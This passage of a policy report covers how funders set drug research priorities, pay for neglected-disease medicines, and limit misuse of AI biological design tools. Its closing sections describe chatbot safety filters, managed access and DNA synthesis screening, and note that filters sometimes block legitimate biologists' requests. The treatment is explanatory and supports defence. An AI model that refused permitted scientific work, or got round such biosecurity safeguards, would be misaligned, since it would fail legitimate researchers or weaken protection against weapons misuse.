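The second step matters more with AI than it did before. Chemists turn the profile into targets for the scoring models, such as a range of solubility that allows a single daily dose. If the charity leaves heat stability out of the profile, it won't affect how the models rank thousands of molecules, and the team may not notice the omission until it has a candidate that needs refrigeration.

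The third step affects the choice most. For example, two projects might be given scores from 1 to 5. Project A is for a common disease that many companies already work on and whose biology scientists understand. Project B is for a less common disease that almost nobody works on and whose science is less certain.

| | Burden | Neglect | Feasibility | Total, equal weights | Total, neglect counted twice |
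|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 5 | 1 | 5 | 11 | 12 |
| Project B | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 15 |

With equal weights A wins by 11 to 10, and when neglect counts twice B wins by 15 to 12. If *w* is the weight on neglect and the other two weights stay at 1, A scores 10 + *w* and B scores 5 + 5*w*, so they tie when *w* is 1.25. Neglect then makes up 38% of the total weight, up from 33% under equal weights. A shift of five percentage points can therefore change which patients get a medicine. No experiment can show whether 1.25 is too much, because the weight is a political choice about how far the charity should favour people whom others have ignored.

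The scores can also mislead. If scientists raised B's feasibility from 2 to 3, the projects would tie under equal weights, so slightly optimistic scoring can affect the result as much as a change of values. A charity should score neglect by research effort alone, because the mismatch ratio already includes burden and using it would count burden twice.

### Daniels and Sabin's four conditions

Reasonable people will disagree about the weights. Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, proposed accountability for reasonableness as a way to handle such disagreement. They developed it for health institutions that cannot afford every treatment. Their premise, according to *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, is that people can agree on a fair process more easily than on principles of fairness. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*,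 a study of a Ugandan hospital, sets out the four conditions the process must meet.

Relevance means that decisions rest on evidence and principles that fair-minded people accept as relevant. For example, a panel could choose A because it would help more patients, but not because the chairman owns shares in it. The third and fourth steps can meet this condition if the panel is broad enough. *What do District Health Planners in Tanzania think about improving priority setting* adds that the full range of reasons can come up only if the full range of stakeholders takes part.

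In the Ugandan wording, publicity means that anyone can find the decision and the reasons for it. Under the higher standard in the Tanzanian study, leaders must communicate them to every part of the public. A charity that only put a long document on its website would meet the Ugandan standard but not the Tanzanian one.

The appeals condition requires a way to challenge a decision and a real chance of changing it, which the sixth and seventh steps provide.

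Enforcement requires voluntary or public regulation to make sure that decision-makers keep to the other three conditions. None of the seven steps provides this. A charity can bind itself through its trustees, and a government can make the procedure a condition of its grants. But nobody can make a private company follow it, and Isomorphic Labs has no duty to explain why it chose one disease over another.

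The relevance condition also doesn't settle how much weight each criterion should get, as the two projects show. One panel gives neglect the same weight as burden and the other doubles it, both for reasons a fair-minded person could accept. According to *If You’re a Rawlsian, How Come You’re So Close to Utilitarianism and Intuitionism?*, a critique of Daniels's work, he concedes a similar problem with his own theory of justice. He accepts that no principle of equal opportunity is precise enough to show how much priority the sickest patients should get when helping others would produce more health in total. The four conditions can exclude bad reasons, but panel members still have to choose among the acceptable ones.

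Daniels and Sabin's defenders would say that a fair process exists for this situation. They have a point, since the alternative is usually the same choice made in private. But a fair process depends heavily on who takes part.

### Who set the weights for WHO's list of bacteria

Antibiotic-resistant bacteria directly caused an estimated 1.14 million deaths in 2021. In 2017 the World Health Organization (WHO) published a list of the resistant bacteria against which new drugs were most needed. *The WHO Bacterial Priority Pathogens List 2024* (Sati, Carrara and colleagues, 2025) explains how the WHO revised that list in 2024.

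WHO picked an advisory group of 23 experts from 120 applications to an open call. The group chose 24 combinations of a bacterium and a type of resistance, and eight criteria: deaths among infected patients, number of cases, years lived with disability, the ten-year trend in resistance, how easily the infection spreads, how well existing measures prevent it, how treatable it is, and how many new drugs are in development. Researchers gathered data on each, and the advisers filled the gaps with their own judgement.

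To find the weights, WHO surveyed 100 experts, including the 23 advisers. They compared pairs of imaginary cases, a median of 43 pairs each, and chose which case in each pair should come first. Software then worked out the weights from their choices. *Klebsiella pneumoniae* that resists carbapenems, a class of last-resort antibiotics, ranked first with 84%, and penicillin-resistant group B streptococci ranked last with 28%.

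Of the 79 experts whose answers WHO used, 46 came from high-income countries and 15 from low-income or lower-middle-income countries. Ten came from Africa. All worked in medicine, microbiology, public health or pharmaceuticals, and the survey had no category for patients. Many were not fully sure of their values, since 37% changed at least one answer when the survey repeated two of its questions.

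Experts from the poorer countries weighted the criteria differently, giving treatability 17% of the weight, against 21% for the whole group, and the number of cases 14%, against 11%. Shifts of that size would come close to reversing the order of projects A and B, but the WHO ranking hardly changed when the team recalculated it with each subgroup's weights. This is probably because A and B have opposite strengths, whereas the worst bacteria do badly on most of the criteria at once.

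The advisers may have influenced the ranking more through the scores, which were the same for every subgroup. Sati and colleagues acknowledge that the data are poor for regions with little surveillance. Mukhopadhyay, Peng and Tun (2025), in *The 2024 WHO bacterial priority pathogens list*, warn that relying on rich countries' surveillance may understate the harm in poor ones, and changing the weights cannot correct for cases that nobody counted. They also object that the criteria cover human health but leave out farms and the environment, where some resistance arises. The 23 advisers chose the bacteria and the criteria, rated the bacteria, and then made up almost a quarter of those invited to set the weights. WHO checked them regularly for conflicts of interest, and nothing suggests bad faith, but experts can capture a process in good faith if they share a view of what it should consider.

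Other countries have relied on experts in the same way. *Prioritisation of infectious diseases from a public health perspective* reports that 77 experts in France set the weights for ten criteria used to rank infectious diseases. The share of patients who die got an average weight of 16, with a standard deviation of 7, so some experts probably gave it more than twice the weight that others did. The average hides that disagreement. A Canadian team handled it better in *An Assessment of Antimicrobial Resistant Disease Threats in Canada*, which ranked 32 pathogens. The team asked a second panel for its own weights and reran the ranking as if a different decision-maker were in charge. Any funder could do this at little cost and publish both rankings, so that readers can see which positions depend on values.

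It's harder to tell whether the WHO list changed which drugs developers made. Regulators have approved at least 13 new antibiotics against the listed bacteria since 2017. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues credit the list with helping, but drugs take so long to reach the market that developers must have started on most of the 13 before the list existed. Sati and colleagues still consider investment insufficient. WHO does well on Daniels and Sabin's conditions of relevance and publicity, and it has revised the list. It removed five entries and added four, including drug-resistant tuberculosis, which it put in the top tier. It fails on enforcement because it cannot make anyone develop a drug.

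### What became of the patients' lists

James Lind Alliance partnerships, of which there have been more than 200, use no numerical weights. A steering group of patients, carers and clinicians runs an open survey to collect questions about a condition. It merges similar questions, removes those that research has already answered, and uses a second survey to cut the list to between 20 and 30. At a final workshop, participants rank the questions in small groups, usually over several rounds with changing membership, until they agree on a top ten. Participants express their priorities through discussion, so a parent can explain why something matters, but outsiders have no figures to check.

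In 2019 two charities began a James Lind Alliance partnership on childhood cancer, which produced 23 questions. For *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance...* (2026), Bish, Gibson and colleagues asked British funders what they had paid for between January 2020 and July 2025. They matched 452 studies, worth nearly £113 million, to the questions. One researcher did the matching, and a second independently coded a fifth of the studies and agreed 88% of the time.

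Studies on the first question, finding effective and kinder treatments, received £94.2 million. Five questions received nothing, including the children's own top priority, a better stay in hospital, with better food, internet, toys and visiting hours.

The result is less damning than it looks. Better food and internet may need a hospital budget more than a research grant. The count also starts in 2020, when the partnership was still collecting questions, so many of the grants came before the list. The study therefore shows how well funding matches the priorities, but not whether the priorities influenced it. The partnership's meeting with 16 funders is more telling. What the funders thought they were funding largely matched what they thought they should fund, so they saw little reason to change.

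Staley and colleagues asked 20 people who knew about 25 partnerships what happened after the priorities were set. They heard of no researcher who had changed plans to take up a priority, or who had dropped a topic because it was missing from a list. Researchers mostly cited the lists to strengthen applications for work they already intended to do. Some interviewees worried that applicants would fit a favourite idea under a broadly worded priority, and funders were unsure how reviewers checked whether applications matched the priorities they cited. The two interviewers had long experience of helping to run these partnerships, which makes their unflattering findings more credible, but 20 interviews can't show how common each problem is.

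Participation can also stop too early. Many partnerships held workshops to turn the chosen topics into precise research questions, but few invited patients. One list included a question about how parenting styles affect treatment for young people with mental health problems, and funders misread it as being about parents who were themselves ill. In a case that went better, a public funder asked for a survey of how the National Health Service manages continence problems in disabled children. Parents pointed out that the survey would miss what families do for themselves. The researchers included this point in their successful application, and two of the parents joined the project as investigators.

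Public dialogues, in which citizens learn about a subject and discuss it before giving their views, carry a similar risk of tokenism. Britain has had a state-funded programme for them since 2004. *Sciencewise bringing the public voice into science and policy making* (Government Science and Engineering blog, 2026) describes its purpose as putting public voices at the heart of science policy. In autumn 2025 DARE UK, a British programme on research with sensitive data, piloted a dialogue on AI trained on such data. DARE UK's *A pilot public dialogue exploring views towards the development and use of AI...* reports that 22 people from one area of Birmingham attended three workshops and were optimistic about the public benefits of such AI. The pilot was a reasonable way to learn how to talk to people who know little about AI, but it would become tokenistic if a minister cited those 22 people as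 the voice of the public.

Surveys reach more people but record their first reactions. *Public skepticism about the use of AI in scientific research* reports a representative survey of 1,465 people in Britain, in which 77% supported public funding of research but only 42% did so when it involved generative AI. A funder of AI drug design should take that gap seriously, but people might answer differently after hearing both sides for three days.

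Priority lists most often fail because nobody funds the research on them. A priority-setting partnership on Lyme disease, whose chronic form is medically contested, could not recruit any clinical researchers to its steering group, and seven years later no British study had addressed any of its priorities. Palliative care received 0.23% of British health research funding in 2022 (£6.47 million of £2.79 billion), according to *Setting research priorities for palliative and end-of-life care*, which describes how a partnership updated the field's list. With so little money, the field will not gain much from a new list.

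Doctors who treat children in emergency departments had the opposite experience. In 2015 a research network in Britain and Ireland drew up a list of priorities from its members' questions, without involving patients or families. *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* reports that most of those priorities have since been studied. This process was less participatory but led to more research, probably because the people who wrote the list would also do the research.

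Patient partnerships can get some of that advantage if a funder commits before the work starts. Partnership leaders told Staley and colleagues that inviting funders to meetings was not enough. It helped more when the charity that ran the partnership also paid for research. At one such charity, the trustees know the ten priorities and expect staff to report progress against them.

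## Paying for the priorities chosen

A ranked list of priorities has no effect until someone funds the project at the top. Push funding pays for research while it is under way, so the funder loses the money if the project fails. Pull funding pays only when a product succeeds, so the developer bears the loss if it fails and wants a larger reward in return. Most new medicines depend on patents, a pull incentive not designed for any particular disease.

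### What patents reward

A patent lets its owner stop others from making or selling an invention, usually for 20 years from the application. The owner of a drug patent can recover the research spending by charging far more than the drug costs to make. The reward is largest for diseases whose patients or insurers can pay most, so by default patents direct drug research toward those diseases, without any official choosing them.

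Patents also favour short trials. Companies usually apply for them before trials start, so each year of testing uses up a year of protection. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, found that companies ran more trials in late-stage cancers, where results come sooner, than in early-stage ones. They estimate that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life as a result. AI design tools don't remove this bias, because they speed up laboratory work but don't shorten trials. Patents work reasonably well when someone can pay for the drug and a trial can show within a few years whether it works, but they do little for malaria.

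Under US and European patent law, only a person can be an inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court ruled against the computer scientist Stephen Thaler, who had named his AI system as the sole inventor in a patent application. A board of appeal at the European Patent Office had turned down his European applications in December 2021. People can still patent molecules they designed with AI, but the rulings leave open how much the person has to contribute.

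US patent law requires a person to have conceived the invention, which means having a definite idea of the complete invention. For a compound, that normally includes its structure and a way to make it. In February 2024 the US patent office told applicants that a person must have contributed significantly to each claim, a test it borrowed from disputes between joint inventors. It withdrew that guidance in November 2025 and now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, but the conception rule still applies. If a chemist asks a model for inhibitors of a viral enzyme and patents the first structure it generates, a rival could argue that the chemist had only a research goal and that no human conceived the molecule. If the argument succeeds, the patent is invalid. The patent is much safer if the chemist picks one structure, changes a group to make it more soluble and works out the synthesis.

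The European Patent Office requires applicants to name a person as the inventor but does not check whether they have named the right one. In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that an applicant could name the person who had prompted the AI. The legal risk is therefore greater in the United States.

For now, the human-inventor rule probably requires little more of companies than careful record-keeping, since chemists still alter and test nearly everything a model proposes. The rule would matter more if laboratories designed and tested molecules and retrained their models without a chemist making any choices, as Teran expects. Companies would then have a legal reason to keep a person involved and to play down what the AI did.

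Prior art, which is everything public before the application date, could do more damage, because a compound that is already public is no longer new. Neither American nor European law requires a human author, so a machine-generated list of molecules can count as prior art against a compound if a skilled chemist could make it from the list and ordinary knowledge. American examiners presume that a publication teaches enough, so the applicant must prove otherwise. The publication need not show that the compound does anything useful.

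A university that posted a list of likely inhibitors for a well-known enzyme, hoping to help patients, might leave the best compound on it without a patent on the molecule itself, and therefore without a company willing to pay for trials. The law professor Benjamin Roin argued in *Unpatentable Drugs and the Standards of Patentability* (2009) that companies routinely drop promising drugs for this reason. The risk is greater if the list comes from a tool such as SyntheMol, which supplies a plausible recipe with each molecule. A list of a billion random structures would hardly matter, because so many molecules are possible.

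A developer can still patent a new medical use of a published molecule, although doctors and pharmacists can often get round such a patent by using a cheap copy sold for another condition. American law also keeps copies off the market for five years after approval of a new small molecule and twelve years for a biological medicine, with or without a patent. Free publication has the advantage of stopping one company from patenting a whole family of compounds it never intends to test. A funder who plans to pay for the trials can publish freely, but one who hopes a company will pay should file for a patent first or publish only the failures.

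### Paying for the work

A grant pays a team for work it has proposed, whether or not the work succeeds. Grants suit questions whose answers nobody can sell, such as which protein matters in a disease. *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) estimated their effect on industry using quirks in how the NIH ranks applications, which give some research areas more money than others of similar merit. It found that an extra $10 million led to between two and three additional industry patents. A patented discovery may never become a medicine, but the result suggests that grants add to commercial research rather than simply replacing it.

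If AI research does gather where data are plentiful, public data sets may be the cheapest way to redirect AI design. The best evidence comes from the human genome. The company Celera sequenced some genes first and sold access to the data, while the public Human Genome Project released others for free. Heidi Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, found 20 to 30% less later research and product development on Celera's genes, even though its restrictions lasted only about two years. OpenBind, a British consortium that started in 2025 with up to £8 million of government money, aims to measure how 500,000 molecules bind to proteins and publish the results. Whether this helps neglected diseases depends on which proteins the consortium picks.

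Free computing time helps a university that cannot afford to train a large model. It is less useful than data, because a team without a laboratory cannot test the molecules it designs with the extra computation. There is no good estimate of how many medicines free computing time has led to.

A non-profit development partnership uses money from governments and charities to take drugs through trials. This model suits diseases for which the science is ready but no company expects a profit. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), founded in 2003, developed fexinidazole for sleeping sickness, a parasitic infection that kills most people who go untreated. The older treatment for advanced cases required infusions in hospital, while fexinidazole is a ten-day course of pills. In the main trial it succeeded in 91% of patients, compared with 98% for the infusions, but the lower success rate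 can be worth accepting where the nearest hospital is days away. DNDi estimates that a wholly new drug costs it €60 million to €190 million, including failures. The full cost is higher because companies contribute compounds and staff time to many of its projects.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), launched in 2017, funds vaccines that have almost no market until an outbreak begins. It gave the French company Valneva about $25 million towards a vaccine for chikungunya, a painful mosquito-borne infection. In November 2023 the FDA approved it as the first chikungunya vaccine. The agency suspended the licence in August 2025 after reports of serious side effects. CEPI's funding supported trials that might not have happened otherwise, but it could not guarantee that the vaccine would be good enough.

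A weakness of all push funding is that the funder has to pick the team in advance and may keep paying after the project stops making sense.

### Promising to buy

A prize pays a fixed sum to whoever first meets a stated standard. It works best when the standard is clear and the work is cheap enough for many teams to attempt. The British Longitude Prize offered £8 million for a quick test to show whether a patient needs an antibiotic and which one. It opened in 2014, and a device that tests urine in under an hour won it in 2024. No drug company would run a phase 3 trial for £8 million, but a prize of that size could pay for better scoring models, which the organisers could test on measurements that no entrant has seen.

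An advance purchase commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist if it meets a stated standard, which the target product profile can supply. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines, which protect children against a common cause of pneumonia. The money topped up the price of early doses, and in return the makers agreed to sell later ones at a low fixed price. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, report three vaccines, more than 150 million immunised children and an estimated 700,000 lives saved. Michael Kremer helped to invent the idea. Two of the three vaccines were already in late development when the donors signed, so the money mostly paid for factories and lower prices. It remains unproven whether such a commitment can lead to the development of a new molecule.

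A buyer who wants to try has to work out how large the promise should be. Suppose preclinical work, everything before the first trial in people, costs $50 million per product, trials cost $150 million, and one product in four succeeds. Each attempt costs $200 million, and a company must expect four attempts for each success. It breaks even when the promise is worth $800 million:

promise = (preclinical cost + trial cost) ÷ chance of success

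If AI halves the preclinical cost, each attempt costs $175 million and the promise must still be worth $700 million.

| What changes | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Promise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $200 million | 1 in 4 | $800 million |
| AI halves preclinical cost | $175 million | 1 in 4 | $700 million |
| Preclinical work becomes free | $150 million | 1 in 4 | $600 million |
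| Trials cost half as much | $125 million | 1 in 4 | $500 million |
| Failing products stop after $50 million of trials | $125 million on average | 1 in 4 | $500 million |
| Twice as many products succeed | $200 million | 1 in 2 | $400 million |

Making design free would save the buyer less than halving the cost of trials, and doubling the success rate would save the most. AI would therefore change the amount much only if it picked better targets, predicted toxicity before patients were exposed, or found the right patients so that trials could be smaller. So far, AI-designed drugs have done better only in phase 1. The example also assumes a higher success rate than the industry's, which is about 12%. At that rate, the same costs would require a promise of nearly $1.7 billion.

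The sum leaves out the cost of waiting to be paid. Including it slightly favours AI. If investors want 10% a year, and a company spends the preclinical money eight years before it is paid and the trial money four years before, the promised payment must rise to about $1.3 billion. Halving the preclinical cost then cuts that payment by 16%, against 12.5% without interest, because the preclinical money is invested for longer.

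A buyer could pay the $800 million as $8 a course on the first 100 million courses, on top of the manufacturing cost. The contract must also specify what happens if two companies qualify. If each expects to share the sales equally, each can count on only $400 million, and both may decide not to start. Cheap design makes rivals more likely, so the buyer may have to reserve most of the money for whoever qualifies first. Such contracts often also include an indemnity against injury claims, which is a cost to the buyer that the $800 million does not include.

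Antibiotics need a different arrangement, because doctors should keep new ones in reserve, while paying per dose rewards companies for selling more. The American company Achaogen won approval for the antibiotic plazomicin in June 2018, sold less than $1 million of it that year and filed for bankruptcy the following April. Under a subscription, the health service pays a fixed annual fee for access, however few doses it uses. Since 2022 the National Health Service in England has paid up to £10 million a year each for two antibiotics, cefiderocol and ceftazidime-avibactam. Over ten years, that comes to as much as £100 million per drug, or about a sixth of the $800 million in the example. This would be ample if larger economies paid in proportion, but one country's subscription will not be enough to get a new antibiotic developed. Both drugs were already on sale when the scheme began, so it has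 not yet shown whether subscriptions lead companies to develop new ones.

### Priority review vouchers

Governments can also reward drug developers with faster reviews. In the United States, a company that wins approval for a drug against a listed tropical disease or a rare childhood disease can receive a voucher that shortens the review of another drug from ten months to six (Everson, 2026, *A rare opportunity*). The company can use the voucher or sell it. It is in effect a prize, and its value depends on what a buyer will pay for a review four months shorter.

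The price of a priority review voucher has varied widely. *Priorities for the Priority Review Voucher* (Ridley, 2017) reports an average of $200 million for the four sold by 2016. The most expensive of them sold for $350 million in 2015, but prices then fell to roughly $100 million for several years before recovering. In October 2026 the rare-disease company Ultragenyx agreed to sell one voucher for $210 million, and a week later it announced the sale of another for $203 million (Ultragenyx, 2026). At that price a buyer must expect about $50 million of extra profit from each month of earlier sales, so vouchers tend to speed up drugs that are expected to sell very well, whether or not patients need them urgently. Congress likes the scheme partly because the reward needs no budget. FDA reviewers do the extra work, and the buyer's customers pay for the voucher through the price of the drug it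 speeds up.

Vouchers have had poor results for tropical diseases. *Priority without progress*, a review from January 2026, covers all 14 that the FDA awarded between 2007 and 2024. The median product won American approval 8.7 years after it was first approved elsewhere or first used in a country with the disease. Only eight of the 14 had WHO prequalification, the quality check that many aid agencies require before they buy. Critics most often cite miltefosine, a drug for the parasitic disease leishmaniasis. India approved it in 2002. Knight Therapeutics won American approval for it in 2014 and sold the voucher for $125 million.

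The scheme worked as it should for moxidectin, a treatment for river blindness. A small Australian non-profit organisation brought the drug to approval in 2018 with money from investors who expected a return from the voucher. The median suggests that this case is the exception. The review recommends giving vouchers only to companies that price the drug fairly and register it where patients live, conditions that would cost little to add.

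By July 2018 the FDA had awarded fifteen priority review vouchers for rare childhood diseases and six for tropical diseases, according to *Is the priority review voucher program stimulating new drug development*. Fierce Pharma's *FDA's rare pediatric disease voucher program revived by 2026 government funding bill* (2026) reports that the childhood total has since reached 63, across 47 diseases. The childhood programme lapsed in December 2024, and Congress revived it in February 2026. It now runs until 30 September 2029, and the law orders the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to study whether the programme works, according to Akin's *Congress rallies to extend rare pediatric disease priority review voucher program* (2026).

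That date is a problem for anyone who starts designing a molecule now. Mprosevir took six and a half years from discovery to approval, which is fast. At that speed, a team that began work when Congress revived the scheme would reach approval in August 2032, almost three years after the vouchers stop. The renewal rewards companies whose drugs are already in trials, and only a much longer one would influence what people design.

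In June 2025 the FDA created another kind of voucher, whose status is now unclear. The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher promised review in one to two months for drugs that fit national priorities, including affordability and domestic manufacture. Companies cannot sell the voucher, so it gives a small company no cash. The agency awarded 22, and 12 of the drugs have been approved, some at least eight months ahead of the usual schedule. On 12 November 2026 Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the programme, with no new vouchers since Commissioner Marty Makary left in May. The health department insists that the pilot continues (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). Critics had also asked whether companies that met President Trump's demands on prices received better treatment. A pull incentive works only if companies believe, years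 ahead, that the reward will still exist, and a pilot that depends on one commissioner cannot give them that confidence.

### Sharing the money with poorer countries

Biological design tools learn from DNA and protein sequences, many of which come from plants, animals and microbes in poorer countries. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity, in force since 1993, and its Nagoya Protocol, a company that collects a physical sample needs permission and must agree to share the benefits. Once the sequence is in an open database, the link between its source and those benefits can disappear. The Cali Fund is meant to restore that link by asking whole industries to pay, so that nobody has to trace each sequence to a product.

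The fund's founding decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), sets an indicative rate of 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue. It applies to companies whose three-year averages exceed two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. At least half of the money should go to indigenous peoples and local communities. The rest supports conservation, biodiversity research and the skills to produce and use sequence data. None of it is set aside for medicines, so the fund pays countries for their contributions but doesn't give their patients access to the resulting drugs.

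Two passages in the text concern AI. The list of industries that may benefit from sequence data includes related scientific and technical services, "including artificial intelligence". Another paragraph covers anyone who runs databases, tools or models that depend on sequence data and make it public. These operators should tell users that they may be expected to pay if they profit, and should require contributors to state the country of origin if they know it. Public research institutions are not expected to pay.

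How this applies to a design company is less clear. If Insilico's revenue continued at its first-half rate for all of 2026, 0.1% would be about $213,000. But a company with billions in the bank, few sales and no profit exceeds only one threshold and owes nothing, and some of the best-funded AI design companies may be in that position. Governments also haven't settled whether a company that designs a protein with somebody else's model has used the sequences the model was trained on. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, the president's draft decision for the October 2026 summit in Yerevan (COP17), invited views on what "direct and indirect use" means.

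The summit confirmed the rates but put off the other main rules until the next summit in 2028, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *Cop17*, a Swedish magazine report. By 10 November 2026 the fund had received $10,588 from five small companies, against hopes of about $1 billion a year, as Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026) reports. The first payment, of $1,000, came from a British AI company, TierraViva AI. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) calls the fund "nearly empty". The president's draft would have allowed early payouts once the fund held $150 million, about 14,000 times what it has.

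No large drug company has paid into the Cali Fund. *Cali Fund receives $7,085 against $1bn target* (UA.News, 2026) estimates that the 15 largest could have contributed $756 million based on their 2025 results. Their combined profits were about $161 billion, and 1% of that would be $1.6 billion, so the estimate is evidently based on companies choosing the cheaper formula. The two formulas, 1% of profit and 0.1% of revenue, give the same amount at a profit margin of 10%, and companies with higher margins pay less by choosing revenue.

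The industry's federation objects that the fund overlaps with existing laws and that many medicines are developed without sequence data. The second objection has some merit, because the decision exempts companies that don't use the data but offers no agreed way to show it. Companies also want a certificate that protects them from further claims, but governments have not decided what legal effect it would have. The simplest explanation, though, is that payment is voluntary, so a company that pays helps its rivals as much as itself. Asianet Newsable reports that only 16% of sequences in the main public databases carry a country of origin, so even a full fund would be hard to distribute to the right countries.

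Open AI tools bring a more immediate benefit. MAIP, a free web service from the European Bioinformatics Institute and its partners, predicts which compounds will block the malaria parasite. Drug companies would not share their measurements, so each trained a model on its own data and shared only the model, which the team combined with the others. A chemist in Accra can now use what the companies learned without seeing their compounds. The method would suit other neglected diseases if companies have tested enough compounds against them.

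Open design software still leaves the expensive steps to someone else. A funder who pays for it should therefore also pay for local testing and write access terms into the grant before a drug candidate exists. DNDi, for example, negotiates in advance for affordable supply in the countries where the disease is common. Once a company owns a successful drug and has paid for its trials, it has much less reason to agree to such terms.

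## Limiting who can design and make dangerous molecules

Free design tools are also available to the few people who would use them to make a poison or a pathogen. Regulators test lawful products to try to catch accidental harm, but deliberate harm needs different controls. Data owners can withhold training data, developers can limit who uses a model, and suppliers can refuse to make the material. Each of these controls also slows down legitimate users, who vastly outnumber malicious ones, so whether they are justified depends partly on how much AI adds to what a malicious person could already do.

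### How much AI helped novices in a laboratory

The best direct evidence is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, from February 2026. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. About four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

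The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

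With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate, giving ten finishers against five, the difference would have been indistinguishable from luck. SecureBio and RAND, two research organisations, later studied the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. A lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only thing holding the novices back. Newer models that make fewer mistakes might help more, but by October 2026 nobody had published a comparable laboratory trial of that year's models.

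The trial is good evidence that a 2025 chatbot could not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it is weak evidence about today's models. It also did not include trained scientists, who are better placed to use a specialised design tool.

### Withholding the most sensitive data

Developers can limit what a biological model learns by leaving some data out of its training. In February 2026 a group of researchers, several of them at Johns Hopkins University, proposed in *Science* that governments sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, an idea borrowed from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Nearly all biological data would fall into level 0 and stay open. Controls would tighten at each step up to level 4, which would cover the small body of measurements that link changes in a pathogen to the harm it can do. Scientists could still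 work with restricted data after checks on who they are and, at the higher levels, under close supervision.

Some developers already use a cruder version. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data for its Evo 2 model, so the model performs poorly on them. Scientists from Arc and Stanford could still use the model family to design the genomes of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria and might lead to new treatments. They published the study in *Science* in August 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

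Missing data hinders designers of vaccines and antivirals most. A model trained without coronavirus proteins would give little help to a chemist looking for another drug like Mprosevir. A system of levels would hinder them less than a blanket exclusion, but experts would have to classify each data set and revise their decisions as science advances. A data set that looks harmless today could become sensitive once someone works out how to combine it with another.

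Nobody can withdraw data that thousands of people have already copied, and further training can restore some of what a developer left out of an open model. Data controls therefore work best on measurements that nobody has made yet, and a funder should decide how tightly to restrict the results before paying for the experiment.

### Checking who uses the model

Managed access means giving a tool only to users the developer has checked, and limiting what they can do with it. The developer usually keeps the model on its own computers, confirms each user's identity and employer, asks what the work is for and records how the tool is used. If someone misuses the tool, the developer can end their access.

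OpenAI took this approach in April 2026 with GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research, which it initially offered only to approved organisations in the United States. CEPI, the vaccine funder, has also chosen managed access for its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, a set of AI tools for designing vaccines quickly when a new virus appears. Waiting for identity checks would be a bigger problem for CEPI's users than for most, because they may need the tools urgently during an outbreak. CEPI could avoid this delay by vetting laboratories in advance, including those in countries where outbreaks are likely to start.

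Managed access burdens some researchers more than others. A large drug company has lawyers and a security department to answer a developer's questions, while a small university may have neither. A chemist in Accra can use the malaria service MAIP without asking permission, but she could not have signed up for GPT-Rosalind at its launch, whatever her qualifications.

Managed access also leaves out most biological design tools. In early 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that only about 3% of 375 biological AI models had any safeguards. That figure overstates the problem because most of these tools pose little danger, but a developer who releases a dangerous one for anyone to download cannot take it back.

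Companies that make general chatbots mostly check conversations rather than users. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to make weapons. Two months later OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent. Both companies use additional models to detect dangerous biological requests and block the answers. These filters sometimes block legitimate biologists' requests, and they cannot protect a model that users run on their own computers. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* argues that China's AI developers have done worse at preventing dangerous answers and release more of their models openly, which makes such safeguards harder to apply.

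In March 2024, a group of protein designers that included David Baker, whose laboratory developed RFdiffusion, published voluntary commitments that more than 170 scientists eventually signed. They promised to assess the risks of their tools and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. The second promise takes little effort to keep, since most large suppliers already screen. But nobody checks whether signatories keep it, and someone with bad intentions would not sign.

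### Screening orders for DNA

A designed protein or virus remains a computer file until someone makes the DNA that encodes it. Most laboratories order that DNA from a specialist company. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calls synthetic DNA the most promising place to intervene, because each order shows what someone wants to make and who they are.

In synthesis screening, the supplier's software compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Companies began doing this voluntarily after scientists announced in 2002 that they had made poliovirus chemically, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

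Much of the burden that screening places on legitimate customers comes from false alarms. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year, one of them is malicious, and its screening software flags 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would investigate about 1,000 harmless orders to find the malicious one. At an hour each, that would take one person about half a year, and those customers would wait longer for their DNA.

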